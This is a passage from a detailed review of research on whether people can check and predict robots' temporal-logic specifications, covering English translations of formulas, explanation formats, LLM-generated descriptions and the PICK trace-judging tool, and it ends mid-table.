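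A 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, *Eventually, Understanding*, presents a model that relates the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a person has already answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. Allowing for differences between students is sensible, since accuracy could otherwise appear to improve with practice merely because stronger students kept practicing for longer. The slides plot the result but don't state the size of any improvement. Even a clear improvement would not show that the tutor caused it, since many users are taking a course at the same time and may be learning from their lectures and homework.

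### What robot users would have to learn

The tutor's designers assume that learners already have a basic understanding of formal logic, and perhaps a lecture or two on LTL. Many people who work with robots have neither. Because the tutor teaches LTL, practice with it would not cover the distances and deadlines in an STL specification.

A bigger difference is that the tutor's English sentences already state the exact requirement, and the learner picks the matching formula from options that always include it. Someone approving a robot's rules usually starts with a looser purpose, such as "deliver the parcels without getting in anyone's way", and has to notice what the rules leave out. All of the proposed rules may be wrong. A learner could become excellent at the tutor's questions without practicing how to check rules against a loose purpose.

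Formal methods courses don't seem to fill the gap. Siu and colleagues write that current training includes little practice in checking specifications by hand, except for checking very small ones or matching individual traces. A more relevant exercise would give learners a set of rules and a purpose, and have them look for edge cases. Software could check each attempt and show a counterexample if the learner missed one. Researchers could evaluate this by randomly assigning people to either the exercise or the same amount of ordinary LTL practice, then testing both groups on new specifications several weeks later. None of these studies made such a comparison.

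Training would also have to be practical for the people who need it. Siu and colleagues think that at least a significant subset of robot users would need these skills if users are to validate robots themselves. A hospital or warehouse could train a few specialists, but the owner of a household robot is unlikely to take a two-month course.

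## Putting a robot's rules into English

People without training in formal notation might still be able to check a robot's rules if software translated them into good English. In the 2023 game experiment, people preferred the English version, but it did not measurably improve their accuracy. That version followed the formula line by line. More fluent sentences might work better, especially if people could also ask the robot why it acted as it did. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that writes fluent English and answers such questions. People rated its explanations more highly than two cruder versions, but nobody tested whether they understood the robot better.

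### A shopping robot with two rules

The robot is in a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It is also able to walk out without paying. It has two rules:

```
⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))
```

G and F have their usual LTL meanings, and o stands for an object in the store. The angle brackets, an addition to LTL, make the planner count the objects for which a rule fails, so breaking a rule for two objects is worse than breaking it for one. The first rule forbids the robot from leaving with an object it has not bought. Kasenberg and colleagues explain the second as an instruction to leave while holding as many objects as possible.

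The rule against stealing has the higher priority, which means that no number of extra objects can justify stealing one. Here is how some of the robot's options compare:

| What the robot does | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one object and leaves with it | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys one object and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both | 2 | 0 |

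The planner first minimizes the number of stolen objects, then the number left behind, so the robot buys one object. The rules do not determine which one, and in the study it bought the glasses.

### From formula to sentence

A program turns each rule into English by fixed steps. For the rule against stealing, they go like this (the published version changes the name of the variable partway through, but here it stays o):

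1. Treat the angle brackets as "for every object", written ∀: `∀o. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))`
2. Move the "not" to the front. "Always not" means the same as "not eventually", so the rule becomes "there is no object for which this eventually happens", with ∃ for "there is": `¬∃o. F (leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))`
3. Turn the part in parentheses into a clause. The action becomes the main verb, and the other facts go into phrases with "while" and "which": "I eventually leave the store while holding o which I have not bought".
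4. Replace the variable with "any thing".
5. Drop "eventually", which English speakers usually leave unsaid, and make the verb negative.

When the user asks for the robot's rules, the program adds "must", which gives "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

Most people would understand this sentence at once. But the program can translate only a small class of formulas, those with a single G or F at the front followed by plain facts joined by "and". It can't produce "Whenever the battery is low, the robot later reaches the charger", because the formula for that sentence has an F inside a G. Kasenberg and colleagues think some extensions would be easy, such as allowing "or", but they are not convinced that every formula in their language has a coherent English version. The formulas the program can translate are also among the easiest to read in symbols,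 so readers probably need more help with the ones it can't translate.

### Asking the robot why

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, observe that researchers had touted temporal logic as a language for interpretable objectives but had done little to explain the behavior of robots that plan with it. Their method answers a "why" question by looking for an alternative plan in which the thing the user asked about does not happen, then comparing it with the original under the robot's rules.

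Suppose the user asks why the robot did not leave the store while holding everything. The program finds a plan in which the robot picks up the glasses and the watch, pays only for the watch and leaves. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but that this "would have broken more important rules". If the user asks which ones, the robot says it would have left with glasses it had not bought. If the user asks one more question, the robot says that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving the watch behind.

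To keep such answers short, the program looks for the smallest set of facts that proves a rule was broken. Three facts about a single moment are enough to prove that the robot stole the glasses: it has left the store, it is holding the glasses, and it has not bought them. The answer can leave out the rest of the plan, however long it is.

Some answers also show what the rules leave open. When the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. If the user asks further, it describes buying the watch instead. This helps users who might not have noticed from the rules alone that they allow either purchase, but only if they think to ask.

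The robot's answers are also based only on the rules it was given. If an engineer had forgotten the rule against stealing, the robot would leave with both objects and truthfully report that it had broken no rules. The owner could discover the problem by asking what the robot did, but only after the theft. To discover it beforehand, the owner would have to read a list with one sensible rule and notice that another was missing.

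### How 89 people rated the explanations

To test the system, Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had usable data from 89. Each person read five transcripts in which someone questioned the robot. There were three versions of the robot's answers:

- **Fluent:** the system's own sentences, as above.
- **Word for word:** the same content, but with the rules rendered symbol by symbol, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".
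- **Vague:** statements that named no rule, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules."

After each transcript, participants rated how far they agreed with three statements, on a five-point scale.

| Statement | F(2, 86) | p | Variation associated with the version | Fluent vs. word for word | Fluent vs. vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | 14.26 | < 0.001 | 25% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
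| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | 16.82 | < 0.001 | 28% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | 5.70 | 0.005 | 12% | p = 0.004 | p = 0.060 |

The fluent version did best on all three, although its advantage over the vague version in trust was not quite significant. The effects are fairly large for a change in wording.

The word-for-word and vague versions did not differ significantly on any of the three ratings. This is the more surprising result, because the word-for-word answers identified the rule the robot would have broken and the object involved, while the vague answers indicated only that some rule existed. Readers apparently got so little from the word-for-word English that seeing the rule did not noticeably change how well they felt they understood. A company that translates its robot's formulas this way could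 reasonably claim to have disclosed the rules, but its customers might feel no better informed than if it had told them only that rules exist.

The two versions may still differ somewhat. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 30 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a smaller difference.

The word-for-word version was also unusually bad English. It dropped the parentheses, so the example above could mean that the robot must never leave the store and must always be holding something it has not bought. One published answer also gets the logic backward. When the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have made the statement about leaving with everything "false". The statement was already false, and the alternative plan would have made it true. If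 participants saw this answer as printed, the mistake may explain some of their low ratings. The indented English in the 2023 experiment kept the formula's structure visible, so it might have been rated much higher.

### Did people understand the robot better?

The ratings are good evidence that people felt better informed by the fluent version, but much weaker evidence that they could have predicted what the robot would do, because nobody asked them to. Kasenberg and colleagues accurately call their measure a "perceived mental model", but later conclude that their explanations can "improve mental models". Baer and colleagues' experiment with line charts gives a reason to distinguish perceived from actual understanding, since self-rated understanding was only weakly connected with accuracy. Kasenberg and colleagues also give no average ratings, so readers of the fluent version may have mostly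 agreed that they understood the robot, or may only have disagreed less than the others.

The experimenters could easily have added questions with right answers, such as what the robot would do if it could afford neither object, or if the store sold three objects and it could afford any two. It would leave with nothing in the first case and buy two objects in the second.

The second question would be particularly good because the English leaves out the part of the rule that determines the answer. The formula makes the robot take as many objects as possible, but users see the sentence "I must leave the store while holding everything." Taken literally, this sentence gives the robot no reason to buy the glasses, because once it cannot have everything, it breaks the rule whether it leaves with one object or none.

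The loss occurs in the first step of the translation, which replaces the instruction to count objects with "for every object". Kasenberg and colleagues knew this and considered a phrase such as "as little as possible", but decided it would make the sentences needlessly complex.

Most readers will probably fill the gap correctly, since it is common sense to bring home what one can. But sometimes a partial purchase is useless. Suppose the owner wants a printer and a cartridge that fits only that printer, and the robot can afford only the cartridge. A robot that counts objects will buy the cartridge, while one with an all-or-nothing rule has no reason to. The program would describe both rules with the same sentence, so the owner could not tell from reading it which rule the robot follows.

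The list of rules also doesn't show their order of importance. The program joins the two rules with "and" and uses "must" in both, so a user who reads the list can't tell that one outranks the other. The user can learn this only from the program's answers to "why" questions.

The phrase "while holding everything" has a less obvious problem. The formula applies to each object separately, so a robot that could make several trips would satisfy it by taking the glasses on one trip and the watch on the next. The English suggests that it must carry both at once. The difference has no effect in the version that Kasenberg and colleagues used in 2020, because the run ends when the robot leaves the store. For a warehouse robot, though, the difference could determine whether carrying parcels one at a time is allowed.

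These omissions don't make the sentences harder to read, and probably make them easier, so a rating of how clear an explanation seems cannot detect the omissions.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can attempt to describe any formula, including the nested ones that Kasenberg and colleagues' program cannot handle. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (Halili, Spoletini and Grubb, 2025) reports a classroom study of this approach. Students learned LTL, then interpreted formulas with and without descriptions written by a language model. Their interpretations could be checked for correctness, unlike ratings of clarity.

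Halili and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. They used what they learned in the classroom to improve the prompt (the instructions they gave the language model), then evaluated the quality of the new descriptions. The classroom comparison therefore covered only the earlier descriptions.

*Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru and colleagues, 2026) investigates how students use a language model's explanations while translating LTL into English, and how those explanations can support them. Translation is a useful exercise, but it would be a poor test of understanding here, because a student could reword the explanation without looking at the formula. Giving students traces and asking which ones satisfy the formula would be more informative. For `red U blue`, one trace should have the red light on forever and the blue light never on, because many trained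 readers wrongly think this satisfies the formula.

Unlike a fixed translation program, a language model may omit different things each time it translates a formula, and it may describe what its author probably meant instead of what the formula requires. A fixed program makes the same omissions every time, so an engineer can find them once and warn users about them.

A language model that describes a formula in English could hide an error in it. In Choi and colleagues' example, an extra G turned a temporary ban on entering a restricted area into a ban for the whole mission. Suppose a second language model described this faulty formula as "Stay out of the restricted area until you reach the goal." The operator would approve the incorrect description because it is fluent and matches the command, and would miss the mistake they were supposed to catch.

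Hiding the original command from the second model might help, though the model could still match the formula to a familiar pattern and leave out the extra G. Researchers could measure the problem by giving a language model formulas with deliberate mistakes and counting how often its descriptions preserve them. A description that keeps a strange requirement is much more useful to a person checking a robot's rules than one that replaces it with a more usual one.

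### Telling a supervisor what to expect

Describing a robot's rules in English can also change how people act around it, whether or not it improves their understanding. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested whether supervisors watch a robot less closely after hearing what it is supposed to avoid.

Sixty adults each supervised three runs of Cozmo, a small robot on treads, as it crossed picture maps about a meter wide. Each run lasted about a minute. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on the map of space. At the same time, they played Snake, a video game they could not pause, so they could lose points whenever they glanced at the robot.

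The experimenter told everyone which squares to watch for. Half the participants also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets", or the equivalent for the other maps. That rule would be `G ¬comet` in temporal logic, which the experiment did not use.

Rosenthal and Carter expected people who heard the explanation to trust the robot more and therefore concentrate on the game. They counted key presses and lost games in the ten seconds before and after each moment when an error could occur. The explanation had no significant overall effect on either. On the first two maps, people who had heard it tended to press more keys and lose fewer games, but by the third map the difference had disappeared. This change across maps was significant for key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014). Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps until people have seen enough of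 the robot to judge it for themselves.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The follow-up comparisons between pairs of conditions were not significant, although one figure's caption describes the difference in key presses on the first two maps as significant. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the difference could have disappeared because of something about the third map rather than growing familiarity.

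The explanation had no significant overall effect on how dependable or predictable people rated the robot, or on how much they said they trusted it. Seeing the robot make an error did lower their trust.

The explanation did seem to affect how people interpreted errors. People who had heard it rated "The robot was malfunctioning" higher after an error than after a clean run. Without the explanation, ratings after an error fell in between and did not differ significantly from the others. This makes sense, because someone who knows only to press a button when the robot reaches a comet has no particular reason to think anything has gone wrong. The explanation gave people a standard for judging the robot, which is a modest gain in understanding.

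Whether a supervisor should watch less closely depends on how reliable the robot is. This robot did what it was "programmed to avoid" in two of the three runs each participant saw, so anyone who relaxed because of the explanation trusted it too much. That did little harm in this experiment, since participants generally reported errors quickly and accurately, and the explanation had no significant effect on how long they took. With a harder task than Snake, or a robot that could hurt someone, a supervisor might not notice an error in time.

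Rosenthal and Carter measured attention and opinions, but did not ask participants where the robot would go next. In a follow-up experiment, *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation*, Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter found that explanations significantly affected how well people predicted a robot's path. Those explanations described a particular route, whereas "avoid the comets" allows any route that misses them.

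## Predicting a robot's actions from trees, programs and text

Other experimenters have scored people's predictions of what a robot will do next. In one experiment with 231 people, decision trees helped readers predict a simulated car's moves better than text did, although they rated the text as more useful. But these readers had a description of the car's policy, and predicting from a policy is easier than working out what a specification allows.

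### Why a policy is easier to predict from

A policy determines what the robot does in each situation, while a specification usually leaves several moves open. In the grid game from the first example, a robot at (2,1) can move up, move left or stay put without breaking its specification. Here is one possible policy for the same board:

```
In column 7?
├── yes: in row 1?
│        ├── yes: stay
│        └── no:  move down
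└── no:  below row 3?
         ├── yes: move up
         └── no:  move right
```

At (2,1), the robot is not in column 7 and is below row 3, so it moves up. The reader answers two questions and finds the action at the end of the branch. The reader doesn't have to plan a route or think of alternatives, because whoever made the policy has already chosen among them.

If nothing else on the board moves, this policy also produces exactly one trace from each starting square. From (1,1), that is Trace A, the safe ten-step route. Someone checking the policy from that square has to examine only this trace, rather than every trace the specification permits. The advantage shrinks in traffic, where the robot's path also depends on what other drivers do.

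Changing "below row 3" to "below row 2" makes the policy produce Trace B, which passes right beside the opponent and loses. A reader could predict every move correctly without noticing the danger, because predicting the next move doesn't require comparing the path with the danger zone. A high prediction score is therefore good evidence that people can follow a policy, but weaker evidence that they would reject a bad one.

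### What a fair prediction test needs

Researchers call a system simulatable if people can work out its behavior from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing this. In forward simulation, a person sees a situation and an explanation and predicts the system's response. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees how the system responded to one situation, then predicts its response to an altered one. On the grid, for example, a person might see the robot move up from (2,1), then predict what it would have done at (2,3). Under the first policy above, it would have moved right.

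People can often guess the action correctly without the explanation. For example, anyone who has ridden in a car can look at a picture of a bend and guess which way the driver will steer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises a similar concern that language models, when researchers use them in place of human readers, can bypass the explanation altogether. A test therefore needs to measure how well people predict without an explanation.

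Some 2026 experiments compare predictions made with and without an explanation. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), participants watched clips of a robot talking with two people. Each clip paused just before the robot intervened, and participants predicted whom it would address and what kind of remark it would make. In one task they had an explanation of the robot's decision, and in another they first predicted without one. The experimenters masked the answer in the explanation so that participants couldn't copy it.

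People's own opinions can also distort their predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people guess a language model's yes-or-no answers, first without and then with its explanation. The instructions told them to guess what the model would answer even if they thought it was wrong. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) addressed the problem by disguising the terrain. One of its robots lost points for driving through mud, but participants saw the mud as yellow squares, so they couldn't rely on a hunch that robots avoid mud. The experimenters then scored participants' predictions in environments the participants had not seen.

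### Guessing how a driving network will steer

Ten people took part in a small test by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, which also has a version titled *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*. The policy was a small neural network that steered a simulated car from camera images. Wang and colleagues described the activity of its artificial neurons with "logic programs", which are lists of conditions joined by "and". They produced them in three steps:

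1. For each neuron, train a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from facts about the car, such as its speed, its distance from the lane center and the curvature of the road.
2. While the car drives, use the neuron's activity to infer which branch of the tree applies.
3. Collect the conditions along that branch, for example that the car is right of the lane center and moving slowly.

Participants saw the camera image and the logic programs, then chose between a left and a right steering angle. They could also answer that they didn't know. Someone guessing between the two angles would be right half the time.

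| Network | Correct predictions (mean ± standard deviation) | Questions on which people did not mark the program as unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy, a sparsely connected design | 64.8% ± 6.5% | 97.1% |
| Other designs | 60.3% ± 5.3% | 81.4% |

Wang and colleagues recorded response times but do not report them. The questionnaire had 144 questions and took roughly 20 minutes, which works out at about eight seconds per question. (The two sets of questions they describe add up to only 124.)

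They conclude that the logic programs helped people understand the robot, because accuracy was above 50% for both kinds of network. But participants could also see an image of the road, and nobody made predictions from the image alone, so participants might have scored just as well without the programs.

The logic programs were not complete policies, either. They described the car's situation but did not give a steering angle, so the reader still had to work out how the car would respond. The descriptions were also unreliable. In the driving task, only 60% of the conditions inferred for the neural circuit policy were true of the car's actual situation, compared with 52% to 62% for the other designs. If participants read these inferred conditions, as the description of the questionnaire suggests, an accuracy of 65% is not surprising.

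People seemed much more satisfied with the programs than their accuracy in predicting the robot's actions justified. This is partly because the questionnaire counted anyone who left the "not helping" checkbox blank as satisfied. Wang and colleagues also report that satisfaction and accuracy rose together, but they base this on only two pairs of averages. They describe the test as a minimal experiment and call for a more thorough one.

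### A simulated car on a highway

A much larger experiment compared several formats. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants predicted the moves of a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and each person saw the car's policy in one of four formats:

- a decision tree
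- a basic text description, which a template generated from the tree
- a modified text description, with simpler language and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and, after each one, predicted the car's next sequence of actions from five options, including "none of the above". Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants then repeated the four predictions with the explanation in front of them and filled in a questionnaire about how useful and easy to use they found it.

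Tambwekar and Gombolay report differences between the formats instead of each group's percentage of correct answers.

| Format | Predictions with the explanation | Rated usefulness | Rated ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Best: more correct answers than with either text version | Lower than modified text | Higher than the program |
| Program | Larger improvement in score than with modified text | Lower than modified text | Lowest |
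| Basic text | About 1.1 fewer correct answers out of 4 than with the tree | No significant difference reported | Higher than the program |
| Modified text | About 1.3 fewer correct answers out of 4 than with the tree | Higher than the tree or the program | Higher than the program |

The tree's advantage of more than one extra correct answer out of four is large. Yet people rated the modified text as more useful than the tree by an estimated 29 points on the questionnaire's scale, and more useful than the program by 48 points. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

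The "improvement in score" also took confidence into account. Participants gained between 0.2 and 1 point for a correct prediction, depending on how confident they were, and lost the same amount for a wrong one. The improvement was each person's total after the explanation minus their total before it. Someone who was wrong with moderate confidence (-0.6) and then right with high confidence (+0.8) would improve by 1.4 on that question. Compared with the modified text, the tree improved scores by about 2.5 points more and the program by about 1.4 points more.

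The tree and the program had a significantly smaller advantage over the modified text among people with little computer science experience, so these averages may not describe every reader well. If the published estimates can be added together, the tree's lead in this group falls from 2.5 points to about 0.4, and the program's disappears. This group matters because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. One participant called the program "functionally useless", and Tambwekar and Gombolay write that people with little programming experience often found it confusing.

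We also can't tell how much any of the explanations helped. Everyone saw the same clips twice, and some people may have improved just from the second look. A group that repeated the predictions without an explanation would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition. The comparison between formats is still fair, because everyone got a second look.

In the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment, by contrast, format had no significant effect. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the difference in results. To predict a move from a tree, a reader follows one branch to an action, and the layout shows which branch to follow, whereas a reader using a text description has to find the sentences that apply. In the capture-the-flag game, readers had to find the losing plan, and no format showed it to them.

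The highway experiment also shows that correct predictions may reveal little about safety. The same policy produced all the videos, but the car reached the finish line in half of them and crashed in the other half. People who saw the crash had a less favorable attitude toward the explanation but predicted no better or worse. Nobody asked those who had only seen the car succeed whether its policy could cause a crash. That question would have been closer to what a person must decide before letting a robot start work.

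### Turning a tree into a short explanation

A reader may not need the whole tree to predict the next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate a robot's policy, then select the branch that applies to the current situation. A language model turns this branch into a short explanation in English.

One of their examples shows why this can be useful. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, an engineer robot moves east. Someone who sees only this move can't tell whether the robot is going to explore a new room or clear some rubble, and its next action depends on which. If the active branch checks only for unexplored rooms, the robot is probably exploring and will ignore rubble it can see.

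Zhang and colleagues report that participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful for prediction as a human expert's explanations. This result is encouraging for short, specific English explanations, unlike the highway experiment's result for text descriptions of a whole policy.

The explanations can still be wrong in ways that readers may miss. Zhang and colleagues had an expert check 20 of GPT-4's explanations of a robot that was exploring with a long-term goal. Of these, 90% were right about the robot's strategy, but only 25% were right about its particular goal. They also report that laypeople tended to struggle to spot invented facts in explanations. A person could therefore predict the robot's next move correctly while being wrong about where it was going.

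### Working with a robot teammate

Predictions are most useful when someone can act on them. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, where a person and a software-controlled robot worked together on a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot collected materials and crafted some of the parts. The person did all the building and could also collect materials.

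The robot used two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's action. Paleja and colleagues compared three displays: no explanation, a short status phrase giving the trees' current outputs, and the full trees with the active branches highlighted.

The researchers tested whether people understood the robot before testing whether the explanations improved teamwork. In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of gameplay with each display. Every two minutes the screen went blank, and the participants answered multiple-choice questions about three levels of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

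| Level | What the questions covered | Status phrase, compared with no explanation | Decision trees, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What the person and the robot were doing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2. Comprehension | What the robot could do and which facts it used to decide | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| 3. Projection | What the robot would do next, or under different conditions | No significant difference reported | Better (p < 0.05) |

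The trees helped people answer the level 3 questions, which covered both forward and counterfactual prediction, even though people had to answer from memory. The level 2 result is less impressive because the trees displayed the answers to some of the questions. Only the trees helped with prediction, which makes sense because a tree shows what would change the robot's current decision, while a status phrase only describes that decision.

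A second experiment tested whether the explanations helped people finish the house sooner. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built it once alone and then three times with the robot, using a different display each time. Their solo building times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues called the 13 slower builders novices and the 17 faster ones experts. These labels refer to Minecraft skill, not knowledge of robots or logic.

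The novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. The trees gave them no significant benefit over no explanation. The experts were significantly slower with explanations, and slower still when the display showed what the robot inferred about their actions as well as the action it chose. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts lost more time paying attention to the display than they saved by understanding the robot, which may already have behaved much as they expected.

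The trees helped people predict the robot's actions in the first experiment, but did not make either group faster in the second. Participants still rated the robot with trees as more intelligent and more positive as a teammate than the robot without explanations, although both had the same programming.

Readers should treat the split between novices and experts with some caution, because the experimenters made it after looking at the building times, and the groups were small. The result also applies less directly to robot specifications, because participants had to build a house under time pressure, whereas a supervisor can read the rules before the robot starts work. The experiment is better evidence about explanations that appear on a screen while people are busy.

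### Following a faulty assistant

An explanation can also do harm by persuading someone to accept bad advice. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) tested how often people followed a faulty navigation assistant. Seventeen participants directed a simulated car through a city. At each intersection, the assistant suggested a direction and explained why, and the participant decided which way to go.

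After the first of 11 tasks, 30% of the assistant's suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that it would make mistakes and that an irrelevant reason was the sign of one, so they should reject advice like "We should turn left because it's near noon." The assistant gave its reasons as a sentence, a decision tree, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a scene that supposedly mattered to the decision.

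People accepted significantly less bad advice with sentences than with saliency maps. Tambwekar and colleagues report no significant difference involving trees. Participants also liked the sentences best and the trees least, but at least five of the 17 participants did best with a tree or a saliency map.

Every suggestion in this experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show that the explanations caused people to follow bad advice. The assistant was right 70% of the time and had information about where hidden obstacles were, so people had a sensible reason to follow it even without explanations. Tambwekar and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led people to trust an agent blindly, but their own results concern only which kind of explanation leads to fewer mistakes.

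The clues were also unusually easy to use, because an irrelevant reason such as the time of day stands out in a sentence and participants knew to look for one. A real assistant with a faulty map might give a relevant reason, such as "this is the shortest route", and still be wrong. To notice that mistake, a person would have to check the claim, which is much harder than spotting an irrelevant reason.

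### Decision diagrams and automata

There seems to be no well-known experiment in which people read decision diagrams or automata (diagrams of states connected by arrows) of robot tasks and answered questions that could be marked right or wrong, although a less prominent one may exist. Software often converts a temporal-logic formula into an automaton to track which parts of a task the robot has completed, so engineers could show people these diagrams fairly easily.

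Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*. They studied how best to present logical statements to people, using explanations from software agents in highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) notes that the forms tested included disjunctive normal form, which lists alternatives such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", and conjunctive normal form, which lists requirements such as "(A or B) and (C or D)".

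Booth and colleagues started from a standard computer science classification of logical forms. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* compares such forms, including a type of decision diagram, by how compact they are and which questions a computer can quickly answer about them. Neither property guarantees that a form is easy for people to read. In a decision diagram, for example, several branches can lead to the same test, so a reader who reaches it can't tell from its position which earlier answers led there.

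Automata might help with one of the hardest parts of reading a specification. Recall the faulty capture-the-flag rule that requires blue to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. Blue starts at home, so half of the task is complete before it moves. Leaving out the time limit, the relevant part of the automaton has only one arrow between states:

```
[home visited] ── blue reaches the flag ──> [home and flag visited: satisfied]
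```

Nothing in the diagram requires blue to bring the flag back. Someone tracing the arrow might notice this more easily than someone reading the formula. An experimenter could test this by giving people either the formula or the automaton and counting how many in each group find the losing plan.

The benefit would probably be limited to small tasks. A formula for visiting ten rooms in any order needs only ten short parts, one for each room, but its automaton needs 1,024 states, one for each combination of rooms the robot might have visited so far.

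## Judging example behaviors instead of reading formulas

A person can also check a specification without reading it in any form. Software can show the person example behaviors, ask which are acceptable, and use the answers to choose among several possible formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called PICK that does this. In its LTL study, participants who were not assumed to know LTL arrived at the right formula 56% of the time. In earlier studies, people with LTL training got it right about 44% of the time, but they had to write the formula themselves.

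### How PICK chooses a formula

PICK is for people who want a language model to turn an English description into a formula. It works like this:

1. The user describes the requirement, and the language model writes several candidate formulas. About four is a good default.
2. The software groups together candidates that allow exactly the same traces.
3. It computes traces on which the remaining candidates disagree and shows the user two at a time.
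4. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or answers "unsure".
5. The software converts the answers into votes, drops candidates that do badly, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has one well-supported candidate or none.

To separate formula A from formula B, the software looks for a trace that satisfies "A and not B" or "B and not A". Both are also LTL formulas, so existing programs can find such a trace or show that none exists.

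When the user accepts a trace, every candidate formula that allows it gets an upvote and every one that forbids it gets a downvote. When the user rejects a trace, the candidates that allow it get a downvote, but the others get nothing. If the others got upvotes, a candidate could win just because the user had rejected everything else. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and in the studies a winner also needed at least four upvotes. Prasad and colleagues first eliminated candidates after a single downvote, but that left many people with none.

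If the user's answers rule out every candidate formula, either no candidate fits the requirement or the answers contain mistakes or contradictions. This result can still be useful because the user learns of the problem before a planner receives a formula.

### One step with a red light

One of the study's problems concerned a panel of colored lights: "Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first." Here are the correct formula and one of the incorrect candidates, with r for "red is on", `!` for "not" and `&` for "and":

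```
Correct:    (!r) U (r & X(G(!r)))
Incorrect:  F(r & X(G(!r)))
```

The incorrect formula requires red to be on in some state and off in every state after it. This only guarantees a last red state, though it sounds like "exactly once". The correct formula also requires red to be off in every state before that one.

Any trace that satisfies the correct formula satisfies the incorrect one too. To tell them apart, PICK therefore needs a trace that only the incorrect formula allows, and it can pair this with a trace that both allow:

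| | Trace 1: on, off, on, then off forever | Trace 2: off, on, then off forever |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Incorrect formula | Allows it | Allows it |
| What the user should answer | Reject | Accept |
| Effect on the correct formula | None | One upvote |
| Effect on the incorrect formula | One downvote | One upvote |

The user only has to count the red states. After one more trace like the first, the incorrect formula will have two downvotes and drop out. The same answers count for or against the other candidates. This problem has nine, and rejecting Trace 1 gives a downvote to four of them, including `F(r)`, which only requires red to come on at some point.

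Sometimes there aren't enough traces to give a wrong formula two downvotes. Another of the nine candidates, `G(r -> X(G(!r)))`, allows red to be on at most once. Considering only the red light, it differs from the correct formula on just one trace, where red never comes on. A later version of PICK requires fewer downvotes in such cases.

### The LTL study

Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them $5 for about half an hour. Participants completed a tutorial and three or four practice questions with feedback. They then worked on three problems, each with an English sentence and pictures of traces, and never saw a formula. The candidates included mistakes that LTL-trained people had made when writing formulas for the same problems in earlier studies.

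Participants arrived at the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0%). In the earlier studies, trained participants wrote a correct formula in 104 of 240 attempts (43.3%) and 59 of 134 attempts (44.0%).

The results varied considerably by problem. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) compare the groups using odds ratios. Odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one, so a ratio above 1 means the PICK users did better.

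| Requirement | Candidates | Median judgments by people who got it right | Odds ratio, PICK vs. 2022 study | Odds ratio, PICK vs. 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 14 | 6.3 (p < 0.001) | 6.4 (p < 0.001) |
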